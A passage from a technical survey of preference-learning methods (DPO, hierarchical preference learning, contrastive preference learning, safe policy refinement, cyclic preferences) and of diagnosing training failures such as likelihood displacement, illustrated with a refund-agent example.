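Compliance was worse with plain DPO than with imitation. However, Lin and colleagues padded the attempts to a common length because they thought DPO required it. The trajectory loss doesn't, so some of DPO's poor result may come from training on placeholders. The test was also small. The percentages in the last column are all multiples of 1/27, so TIPO's advantage over DPO there is probably two tasks out of 27. The first column measures agreement with a recording, not how often the agent completed the task.

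### Combining trajectories, steps and sub-tasks

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, combine three kinds of preference pair in a method called hierarchical preference learning (HPL). Its loss is the sum of an imitation loss and three DPO losses. The first DPO loss compares whole attempts, as in ETO. The second compares everything an expert did after a given point in an attempt with everything the agent did from the same point. The third compares short groups of actions, such as going to the fridge, opening it and taking out an apple.

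A group ends before the task does, so the value of its last state remains in the equation. To account for this value in the labels, Gao and colleagues have the reference agent finish the task five times from the end of each group and use the average final reward as the group's score. This score estimates the last state's value under the reference agent, which differs from the value in the equation only by the effect of later improvement and penalties. Gao and colleagues also train in stages, starting with short groups that differ widely in score.

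The table gives average scores over WebShop, ALFWorld and a database-query benchmark called InterCode-SQL, from three runs with Qwen2.5 models. IPR is an earlier method that compares continuations from individual steps:

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 52.0 | 60.9 |
| ETO (whole attempts) | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| IPR (continuations from each step) | 55.5 | 63.8 |
| HPL, groups of three actions | 56.7 | 66.3 |
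| HPL, groups chosen by GPT-4o | 59.4 | 67.3 |

IPR performs about as well as ETO, whereas Song and colleagues saw performance collapse with step pairs. Because IPR estimates the value of a step from repeated rollouts, this result supports their suspicion that poor labels caused the collapse.

HPL beats both methods, and removing the group comparisons hurt performance more than removing either of the other two DPO losses. The groups need not be very meaningful for the larger model, since cutting the trajectory every three actions achieved most of the gain. The order of training mattered too, as removing the stages in a separate ablation lowered the 7B model's average from 67.8 to 65.3. HPL also uses more pairs and rollouts than ETO, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data.

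The paper's theoretical case for groups is weaker than these results. It proves that groups of a certain length reduce the variance of the loss while adding little bias, but the required length depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\beta = 0.1$, rewards of at most 1 and an allowed bias of 0.1, the formula gives a group length of 528 actions. The proof requires groups shorter than the attempt, but expert attempts in ALFWorld average about ten turns.

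### When to compare trajectories and when to compare actions

Comparing whole attempts is better when a program can check the result, the environment responds predictably and attempts are short enough that a few hundred pairs will cover the common mistakes. It is the only choice if the developer cannot return the environment to an earlier state. Some preferences, such as those about how much personal data an attempt exposed, concern the whole attempt, and a judge may not be able to divide them among the steps.

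Comparing individual actions is better than comparing whole trajectories when the trajectories are long and the developer can find the decision that went wrong. It also helps when responses from tools and users vary randomly, because the developer can average the outcomes of several rollouts from each action before deciding which action to prefer.

A developer can also use both methods within one task. For the refund agent, the look-up is the random step, so the shop should run each opening action with many customers and compare the average scores. Nothing else in the example is random once the record is open, so the shop can then let the agent finish the case twice from the same record and compare the two endings directly.

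## Learning control from compared segments of behaviour

Robots and simulated agents often learn from comparisons of short clips. A person watches two clips, each a few seconds long, and picks the one that shows better behaviour. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari players this way. Clips are quick to judge, but they may start in different states and usually end before the task does. The state values therefore don't cancel, as they do between two complete attempts at the same task.

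### Why summed reward is a poor model

Most work on learning from clips assumes that judges add up the rewards in each clip and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) calls the summed reward the partial return and argues that people don't judge by it.

If a robot earns a point only for reaching a goal, two clips that both stop short of it have the same total. Judges who compare totals should therefore split evenly, even if the robot moves towards the goal in one clip and away from it in the other. Knox and colleagues also compare a car speeding towards a brick wall with a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. If the first clip ends just before the impact, it has the higher total, because only the second car has lost any points.

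They propose that judges go by regret instead. The regret of a clip with $k$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{k}\left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

If the environment responds predictably, the values of the intermediate states cancel, and the regret becomes

$$V^*(s_1) - \left[\sum_{t=1}^{k} r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{k+1})\right]$$

A segment's regret is the value of its first state minus the sum of the points collected and the value of its last state. Take an agent that loses one point per step until it reaches a goal ten steps away. If it takes two steps towards the goal, it has lost two points and is eight steps away, so its regret is $-10-(-2-8) = 0$. If it takes two steps in the wrong direction, it has also lost two points but is twelve steps away, so its regret is 4. Under a Bradley–Terry model based on regret, judges would prefer the first segment 98% of the time.

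Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to identify the optimal policies, but that comparisons based on summed reward sometimes are not. For example, suppose a safe action earns nothing, while a risky one wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average, but would be worse if the prize were 9 points. Judges who always pick the clip with the higher total give the same labels in both cases, because they prefer a win to the safe action and the safe action to a loss.

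Noise in the labels would help here, because the percentages would then reflect the size of the prize. It would not help detect a constant added to the reward at every step, because that leaves the difference between two equally long clips unchanged. Adding two points per step would turn a penalty of one point per step into a gain of one point, and an agent trained on the changed reward would avoid the goal for as long as it could.

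Knox and colleagues tested the regret and summed-reward models of preference by hiring workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. The regret model predicted the workers' choices better, and reward functions fitted with it led to policies that better matched what people wanted.

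The vehicle always moved as directed, so the experiment could not test how people judge luck. In the refund example, judges who add up points would favour a lucky immediate refund more than 99% of the time over a clip that ends just after the look-up. Judges who go by regret would favour the look-up clip 80% of the time. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the questions are worded, so a developer who relies on the regret model should ask people to judge the decisions. The regret model also assumes that judges can recognise good decisions.

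### Contrastive preference learning

In Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, the regret model leads to a loss on the policy, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. The derivation of contrastive preference learning (CPL) starts from an objective that rewards randomness, with no reference policy:

$$V^*(s) = \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q^*(s,a) - \beta\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

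Hejna and colleagues write $\alpha$ for the temperature, which has the same role as $\beta$ here. By the argument that gave the optimal policy for DPO, the solution is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives the equation on which the method depends:

$$Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = \beta\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

The advantage of an action is the temperature times its log-probability. Regret is negative advantage, so the score that judges give a clip is $\beta$ times the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model, and replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, gives the loss for a chosen clip $c$ and a rejected clip $r$:

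$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t\in c}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t) - \beta\sum_{t\in r}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right)\right]$$

Each advantage already accounts for where the agent started and ended up, so no state value has to cancel. The clips can therefore begin in different states and stop at any point. The environment can also be random, provided that judges ignore luck.

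The alternative of fitting a network to the advantages and deriving a policy from it is difficult with continuous actions, because the values of $e^{\mathrm{Adv}/\beta}$ must add up to one in every state and this is hard to enforce in the network. A policy meets this condition automatically. The condition also rules out adding a constant to every score, which Hejna and colleagues use to prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited comparisons if the labels follow the regret model.

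### DPO as a special case

Suppose each clip is one action long, both clips start in the same state, and the task ends after that action. The advantage of an action is then $r(s,a) - V^*(s)$. The value $V^*(s)$ is the same for both clips, so it cancels and leaves the Bradley–Terry model on rewards that DPO uses.

The loss above has no reference policy, so with one-step clips it reduces to DPO without the reference terms. If the objective penalises distance from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ instead of rewarding randomness, the advantage is the implicit reward, as in DPO, and every log-probability in the loss becomes a log-ratio. With one-step clips, the result is the DPO loss. With longer clips, it has the same form as the trajectory loss for language-model agents, apart from the discount.

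In DPO, the reference policy affects the training objective but not the meaning of the labels, because the value of the shared state cancels. When the compared clips come from different states, the labels must reflect advantages that include the penalty for leaving the reference. Hejna and colleagues suggest that this assumption might be reasonable if people see only a fixed set of behaviours and don't imagine others. A version they tested with a cloned reference policy worked in many settings, even though their labels did not include the penalty.

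### Ties between policies

A fixed dataset rarely determines a unique policy. Hejna and colleagues show this by treating the loss as a logistic regression. Each comparison is a row with one entry per state-action pair, equal to $\gamma^t$ for actions in the chosen clip, $-\gamma^t$ for those in the rejected clip and zero elsewhere. There are usually far more pairs than comparisons, so many changes to the log-probabilities leave the loss unchanged.

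The loss does not limit the probability of an action that no one has judged, as with escalation in the refund example. In Hejna and colleagues' example, judges compare only two of three actions and split evenly between them. A policy that gives the three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 minimises the loss, but so does one that gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A robot following the second policy could soon reach states outside the data.

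To break such ties, they multiply the rejected clip's sum by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t\in c}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t) - \lambda\beta\sum_{t\in r}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right)$$

Raising the log-probabilities of both clips by the same amount now lowers the loss. In the example, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the loss is 0.88 for the policy that keeps to the judged actions and 1.43 for the other policy. Without $\lambda$, the loss is 0.69 for both.

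The correction also changes what the policy learns from the judged actions. If 80% of judges prefer one of two actions at $\beta = 1$, the ordinary loss makes that action four times as probable as the other, which gives it a probability of 80% if there are no other actions. With $\lambda = 0.5$, its share rises to about 83%, and the probability of any action outside the comparisons falls to zero. The refund agent would then never escalate, because no one had judged that action.

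In the robot experiments, the policy outputs an average action with a fixed spread around it. Apart from constants, the log-probability of a recorded action is then minus its squared distance from that average. Training pulls the average towards the actions in chosen clips and pushes it away from those in rejected ones. Suppose all judges prefer a goodwill credit of £12 to one of £8 in the same state. At $\lambda = 1$ the average rises without limit, while at $\lambda = 0.5$ it stops at £16. If the clips visit different states, there is no such limit even at $\lambda = 0.5$, because the average in a rejected clip's state can keep moving away from the rejected action unless another pair favours an action in that state.

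### Simulated robot arms

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm such as opening a drawer or pressing a button:

1. They trained a policy for each task until it succeeded about half the time. The actual rates ranged from 16% to 60%.
2. They recorded 2,500 attempts by each policy and cut clips of 64 steps from them.
3. They trained an expert program to a 100% success rate and used its value estimates to label pairs of clips by regret.
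4. They trained a new policy to imitate the clips, and then trained it on the comparisons with $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and no discounting.

The sparse datasets had 20,000 clips and 10,000 comparisons, so each clip appeared once. The dense datasets had 2,500 clips and about 3.1 million comparisons, one for every possible pair. The main baseline was P-IQL, which fits a reward model to the comparisons and then learns a policy by offline reinforcement learning.

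When the policy received the positions of objects as numbers, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks with sparse comparisons and did better still with dense ones. When the policy received images, CPL and P-IQL performed about equally with sparse comparisons, but with dense comparisons CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on a fifth. CPL also did better than imitating only the best recorded attempts. PPO did not consistently beat CPL, even with 3.84 million extra steps in the simulator.

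Training CPL from images for 200,000 steps on one graphics processor took 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and CPL needed 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million. Long clips still take a lot of memory with CPL, because the loss covers every step.

More comparisons per clip helped CPL on every task except sliding a plate. Hejna and colleagues think denser comparisons give the loss more informative contrasts. With dense comparisons, every clip except the lowest-ranked one is also the chosen clip in some pair, which limits how far training pushes the policy away from that clip's actions.

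A program generated the labels in these experiments from the same regret model that the loss is based on, so the results show that CPL can learn from such labels, but not that people produce them. Even these labels were hard to get right, because several ways of estimating the advantage that are equivalent in theory gave different results in practice. The reported scores are the peaks of the learning curves, on the assumption that a developer can stop training before the policy overfits.

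### Mixed results with human labels

Hejna and colleagues also used human comparisons of simulated walking and hopping robots from the D4RL collection of recorded data. There were 100 labels for each dataset that included expert behaviour and 500 for each "replay" dataset, which was too few to train on directly. They therefore fitted a model to predict which of two whole clips a person would prefer, and used its predictions to label many more pairs. The Preference Transformer in the table fits a reward model to the human labels and then uses reinforcement learning. The scores are normalised returns:

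| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, with expert data | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, with expert data | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL was clearly best on one dataset and clearly worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walker replay labels may not follow the regret model, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance. If so, CPL is sensitive to how the judges decide.

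### Correcting for who produced the clip

Recorded data often come from several policies of different quality. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that CPL wrongly treats every clip as the work of an optimal policy. As with labels for single actions, the value of a move depends on who makes the moves after it. They therefore measure regret with $Q^\mu$, where $\mu$ is the policy that produced the clip, and prove that

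$$Q^\mu(s,a) - V^*(s) = \beta\left[\log\pi^*(a\mid s) - \bar{D}(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*;\,s,a)\right]$$

Here $\bar{D}$ is the expected discounted sum of the KL divergences between $\mu$ and the optimal policy in the states that follow. The new term should be small if the clip's policy behaves almost optimally afterwards and large otherwise.

Estimating $\bar{D}$ exactly would require new attempts from every step, so Cho and colleagues use the next $L$ actions in the clip itself. This adds the following quantity to the score of each step, before multiplying by $\beta$:

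$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\log\pi_\theta(a_{t+l}\mid s_{t+l}) - \log\mu(a_{t+l}\mid s_{t+l})\right]$$

When $L = 0$, the method is CPL. As with the reference policy in DPO, the log-probabilities under $\mu$ are fixed, so they change a pair's weight but not the direction of its gradient. The look-ahead also counts most actions twice, once at their own step and once through the steps before them.

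The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over the same six MetaWorld tasks. The mixed datasets combine attempts by policies that succeed 20% and 50% of the time:

| Dataset | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL | Policy-labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, dense | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| One policy, sparse | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Mixed policies, dense | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
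| Mixed policies, sparse | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

The policy-labelled method beat CPL in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, but it was the best of the four methods in only 14. Much of its lead over P-IQL came from one task, picking objects out of a bin.

CPL beat P-IQL in only one of the 24 combinations and beat imitation in three, although Hejna and colleagues had found it better than both on the same kind of task. Cho and colleagues did not retrain the labelling program on the recorded attempts, and they acknowledge that this may have made their labels noisier. All four methods used the same labels, so inaccurate labels may reduce CPL's performance more than that of the other methods.

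If the developer does not know which policy produced a clip, Cho and colleagues suggest assuming that it came from a policy that always takes the recorded actions. This reduced performance only slightly when all the clips came from one policy, but much more when they came from a mix of policies, where the correction matters most.

### Making an existing policy safer

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with an existing policy that performs well but takes too many risks, along with 100 safe attempts and 20 unsafe ones. It goes back to comparing single actions in a shared state, because in continuous control two recorded attempts almost never pass through exactly the same state.

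For each state in an attempt, the method pairs the recorded action with one from the current policy. The recorded action is the chosen one if the attempt was safe and the rejected one if it was unsafe. The loss is the DPO loss on these pairs, with the original policy as the reference, plus an imitation loss on the safe actions.

A sampled action may be safer than the recorded "safe" action, or more dangerous than the recorded "unsafe" one. On a simulated running robot, Verma and colleagues found contradictory labels in about 70% of comparisons early in training and 62% later. The imitation loss has to compensate for this noise. Without that loss, the policy caused less harm but soon lost most of its ability to do the task.

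The table averages their results over seven tasks from Safety Gym and five from Bullet Safety Gym, two sets of simulated control tasks. Both scores are normalised, and a cost below 1 counts as safe. SafeDICE is an imitation method that learns safe behaviour from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled attempts:

| Method | Safety Gym: reward | Safety Gym: cost | Bullet: reward | Bullet: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
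| Original policy | 0.83 | 6.71 | 0.93 | 4.17 |
| Imitation of safe attempts | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Preference loss without imitation | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 1.34 |
| SafeDICE | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| PREFINE | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

PREFINE was safe on 11 of the 12 tasks. On one walking task, training took about 1.5 hours, compared with more than 10 for SafeDICE. But the safer behaviour earned about a fifth less reward on average in Safety Gym and a third less in Bullet. On the Bullet tasks, just imitating the safe attempts did about as well.

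PREFINE needs attempts that are already sorted into safe and unsafe, and its pairs compare nothing else. In Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, judges answer two separate questions: which of two clips does the task better, and whether each clip is safe. The method, PreSa, uses the CPL loss with a reference policy for the comparisons and adds a constraint for the safety labels:

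$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\big(y\,(\psi - z)\big)\right] \ge \delta$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a safe clip and −1 for an unsafe one, $\psi$ is the clip's total implicit reward, and $z$ is the average of $\psi$ over clips. So the policy has to give safe clips above-average implicit reward and unsafe clips below-average implicit reward. A multiplier on the constraint grows while the policy violates it and shrinks once the policy satisfies it, so the developer chooses $\delta$ instead of a fixed weight for safety.

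In Gong and colleagues' main results, which cover 17 simulated tasks, PreSa was safe on 14, imitation of safe clips on seven, and a two-stage method with separate reward and cost models on four. PreSa's rewards were often low. Raising $\delta$ from 0.55 to 0.95 reduced the cost on one task from 1.94 to 0.09, but reduced the reward from 0.35 to 0.19. The synthetic comparisons in these tests were based on summed reward, although the CPL loss assumes they are based on regret. Gong and colleagues argue that this mismatch is harmless when the agent earns rewards throughout the task.

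They also collected human judgements of simulated driving. PreSa drove safely in 85% of test runs, compared with 77% for CPL trained on a single overall preference that mixed progress with safety. With 30 runs on each of two tasks, the difference is about five runs in 60, which gives only weak support for asking about progress and safety separately.

### Preferences that no score can represent

Regret and summed reward both give each clip a single score, so neither can represent cyclic preferences. Cycles arise easily when judges compare several qualities, for example if they prefer whichever robot is better on at least two of position, speed and stability. Adding up people's votes can also produce cycles, even when each person's preferences are consistent.

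In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) replace the score with a function $M$ that gives the strength of preference between any two state-action pairs, with $M(x,y) = -M(y,x)$. A policy is optimal if no other policy beats it on average over the states and actions that each policy visits. They prove that such a policy exists under standard conditions on the environment and needs no memory of earlier states, although it may have to choose actions at random.

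There is no DPO-style loss in their algorithm, Hedged Policy Iteration. In each round, it compares each state and action with those that the current policy typically visits, and treats the average preference as a reward. It then computes Q-values and updates the policy:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta\,Q_k(s,a)}$$

This has the same form as the optimal policy in DPO, with the latest policy as the reference and $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$. With cyclic preferences, the individual policies may never converge, so the algorithm returns a policy that reproduces their average behaviour. The distance from the optimum shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of rounds.

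Colaço Carr and colleagues compared a neural-network version of the algorithm with SPPO, an earlier algorithm for pairwise preferences, on 13 simulated control tasks of up to 2,048 steps. On 12 of them, the neural-network version's confidence interval for learning efficiency was above SPPO's or overlapped it. Only two of the tasks had cyclic preferences, and in the other 11 the preference was the difference between two ordinary rewards. The algorithm must also collect new behaviour in every round, whereas DPO and CPL learn from a fixed set of comparisons.

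## Watching training: falling probabilities and other failures

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall steadily while the policy gets worse. To notice this, a developer has to track each option separately and look at what the policy does when it runs on its own.

### What to log

| Quantity | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | How well the implicit rewards fit the labels | Changes in outputs that no pair contains |
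| Margin | The gap between the two implicit rewards | Whether both options have become rarer |
| Share of pairs ranked correctly | How often the implicit rewards agree with the labels | Which option the policy would choose |
| Log-probabilities of chosen and rejected options, separately | Which way each option is moving | Which outputs gain the probability they lose |
| KL divergence from the reference | How far the policy has moved | Whether the move is an improvement |
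| Task success on new attempts | Whether the agent does its job | Rare failures, and the reason for any change |

The training code already calculates the loss, margin and ranking accuracy, but they are poor guides to quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a similar method whose loss is zero once the margin exceeds a fixed value. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the ranking accuracy was clearly related to how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries.

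Estimating the KL divergence requires outputs sampled from the policy, because an average over the stored pairs would miss any behaviour that isn't in them. The usual estimate is the average log-ratio of the sampled outputs.

### The same loss from two different policies

At $\beta = 0.5$, the refund agent should end with probabilities of about 0.10 for refunding at once (A), 0.83 for looking up the order (B) and 0.07 for escalating (C). A policy with probabilities of 0.01, 0.08 and 0.91 has the same loss:

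| | Before training | Intended policy | Displaced policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Margin of B over A | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Log-probability of B | −1.20 | −0.19 | −2.53 |
| Log-probability of A | −0.51 | −2.27 | −4.61 |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 0.63 | 1.86 |

Under the displaced policy, the agent looks up the order in 8% of cases, down from 30%, and escalates in 90%, although no pair includes escalation. The problem is visible in the log-probabilities and the KL divergence, but not in the loss or margin.

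During training, the average log-probability of the chosen options can fall even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the outputs that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Training can reach the displaced policy because a neural network's actions share parameters. A language model represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding. Each possible next token has a vector too, its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. Suppose each refund action is a single token, with unembeddings of (2, 0) for A, (2, 1) for B and (0, 2.27) for C.

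Training on comparisons of A and B moves the hidden embedding along B's vector minus A's, which is (0, 1). If the unembeddings stay fixed, each unit of movement adds 1 to the logit of B, nothing to that of A and 2.27 to that of C. C gains the most because A and B have so much in common that the direction separating them points more towards C than towards B. After 2.77 units, B is eight times as likely as A, which is the ratio that fits the labels, but the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.01, 0.08 and 0.91.

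In this example, the probability of B first rises from 0.30 to about 0.36, then starts to fall around the point where A and B are equally likely. A developer who checked only the first few hundred steps could miss the decline.

*ACPO* (2026) reports a similar curve for a model that answers questions about images. Under DPO, the implicit reward of the chosen answers rose briefly and then declined to near 2, while that of the rejected answers fell to about −25. Because their reward was still positive, the chosen answers remained more likely than under the reference. Razin and colleagues' definition of displacement compares the start of training with the end, so this run did not show displacement.

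The logarithm also makes it easy to widen the margin through the rejected option alone, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out. Cutting a rejected option's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 widens the margin as much as raising a chosen option's from 0.4 to 0.8.

### A fall that the mathematics requires

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues argue that falling probabilities are to be expected. They average the implicit reward over actions drawn from the reference policy:

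$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right] = -\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The log-ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's, averaged over samples from the reference, is zero at the start of training and negative as soon as the two policies differ. If a developer makes the reference by fine-tuning on the chosen options, those options resemble samples from the reference, so their average log-probability has to fall.

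The refund agent shows that a fall in the log-probability of the chosen actions can be harmless. With a reference fitted perfectly to the chosen actions, DPO raises the probability of B from 0.8 to 0.985 and cuts that of A from 0.2 to 0.015, so the agent more often does what most judges want. The average log-probability of the chosen actions still falls by 0.35, because A is the chosen action in a fifth of the pairs and its log-probability falls far more than B's rises.

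Rafailov and colleagues trained a summarisation model with and without first fine-tuning it on the chosen summaries. With fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries fell. Without it, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the reward of the chosen summaries stayed above zero.

However, the equation limits only an average and does not determine which outputs gain probability. It also can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues observed displacement in models that had never been fine-tuned on the chosen options.

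### Similar options

Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to one prompt and two single-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They fine-tuned the models on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Fall in the chosen answer | Some answers that gained |
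|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability moved to harmless variants of the chosen one. When they had similar meanings, much of it moved to answers that meant the opposite of the chosen one. The explanation is the same as in the refund example. "No" and "Never" have a lot in common, so the direction from one to the other may have little to do with saying no. Because there was only one training example, neither conflicts between examples nor a lack of model capacity can explain the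 result.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden embeddings. Let $H_c$ and $H_r$ be the sums of the model's hidden embeddings over the positions of the chosen and rejected answers. The score, called CHES, is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \|H_c\|^2$$

They ranked the pairs in two chat datasets by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the chosen answers' log-probabilities fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, a simpler measure of similarity that counts changes to the text, did not predict the fall.

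The most worrying result is that DPO can make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests even when it is trained to refuse more. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and sampled two answers to each request. They used a judge model to label each answer as a refusal or not, and always ranked refusals above non-refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Held-out requests showed similar drops. Because the training aimed only to increase refusals, a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the fall.

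*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including limited model capacity and the "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely output shifts most of the freed probability to the output that was already most likely. These mechanisms can operate together, but the single-prompt experiments show that similar options can be enough to cause the fall in probability.

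### A penalty that covers only the data

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, look for the cause in the loss. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, which sums the penalty for departing from the reference policy only over the options in the dataset. That objective does not penalise moving probability to any other option.

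If some option outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it, the best policy under this objective gives every option in the dataset at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference probability. For the refund agent, this limits the look-up's probability to 0.11. If the reward for escalating were 0.16 points higher than for a look-up, the best policy would be exactly the displaced policy. The ordinary penalty, which covers all three actions, would keep the probability of escalating at 0.29.

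This result explains why the loss cannot rule out the displaced policy, but not why training would reach it. That depends on how the network connects the options, which Razin and colleagues analyse.

### When a fall is harmless

A falling log-probability for the chosen options is a reason to check the policy's outputs, but it doesn't prove that there is a fault. DPO has improved many chat models, and Razin and colleagues infer that this displacement is often harmless in chat because a question usually has many good answers.

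A fall can even be desirable. Viano and colleagues note that a preference label doesn't show whether both options are good or both are bad. If the shop's staff compared two rude replies and picked the less rude one, the agent should produce both less often.

Training should also lower the probability of some options that are chosen in some pairs. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, a training step raises an option's probability if its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance the implicit rewards predict. Immediate refunds win 20% of comparisons, but the untrained agent's implicit rewards predict 50%, so the probability of immediate refunds falls.

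The risk is greatest when few outputs are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. An agent also has few correct commands to choose from, and there may be only one valid way to open a particular order record.

### Remedies and their costs

**An added imitation term.** The simplest remedy is to add the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen options:

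$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi_\theta(a_c\mid s)\right]$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.56 for the intended refund policy and 0.79 for the displaced one, so the loss now distinguishes them. *RBTACT* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weight to keep a model that writes peer-review comments on the requested topic when the input is long. The paper's main comparison is with a model that had only supervised fine-tuning, so it does not isolate the effect of the added term.

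The term also trains the model to imitate the minority's choices and makes every response that no one chose less likely. In the refund example, it lowers the final odds of B to A from 8 to about 6.7. More seriously, it pushes the probability of escalation to zero, however small $\lambda$ is, as the tie-breaking term in contrastive preference learning does.

In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, an imitation term prevented the drop in refusals. The term may be essential for agents, because in *Agentic-DPO* preference training without it apparently produced a worse agent than imitation alone.

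**DPO-Positive.** Pal and colleagues proposed this variant in 2024. It subtracts a penalty inside the logistic function, but only when the chosen option has fallen below its reference probability:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_c\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_c\mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_r\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_r\mid s)} - \lambda\max\left(0,\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_c\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a_c\mid s)}\right)\right]\right)$$

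With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is 0.65 for the intended refund policy and 1.01 for the displaced one. Unlike the imitation term, the penalty disappears once the chosen action's probability returns to its reference level. But it also applies to the 20% of pairs in which the immediate refund is the chosen action, so it works against a fall in that action's probability that most judges want. The penalty suits data with consistent labels better than data with real disagreement.

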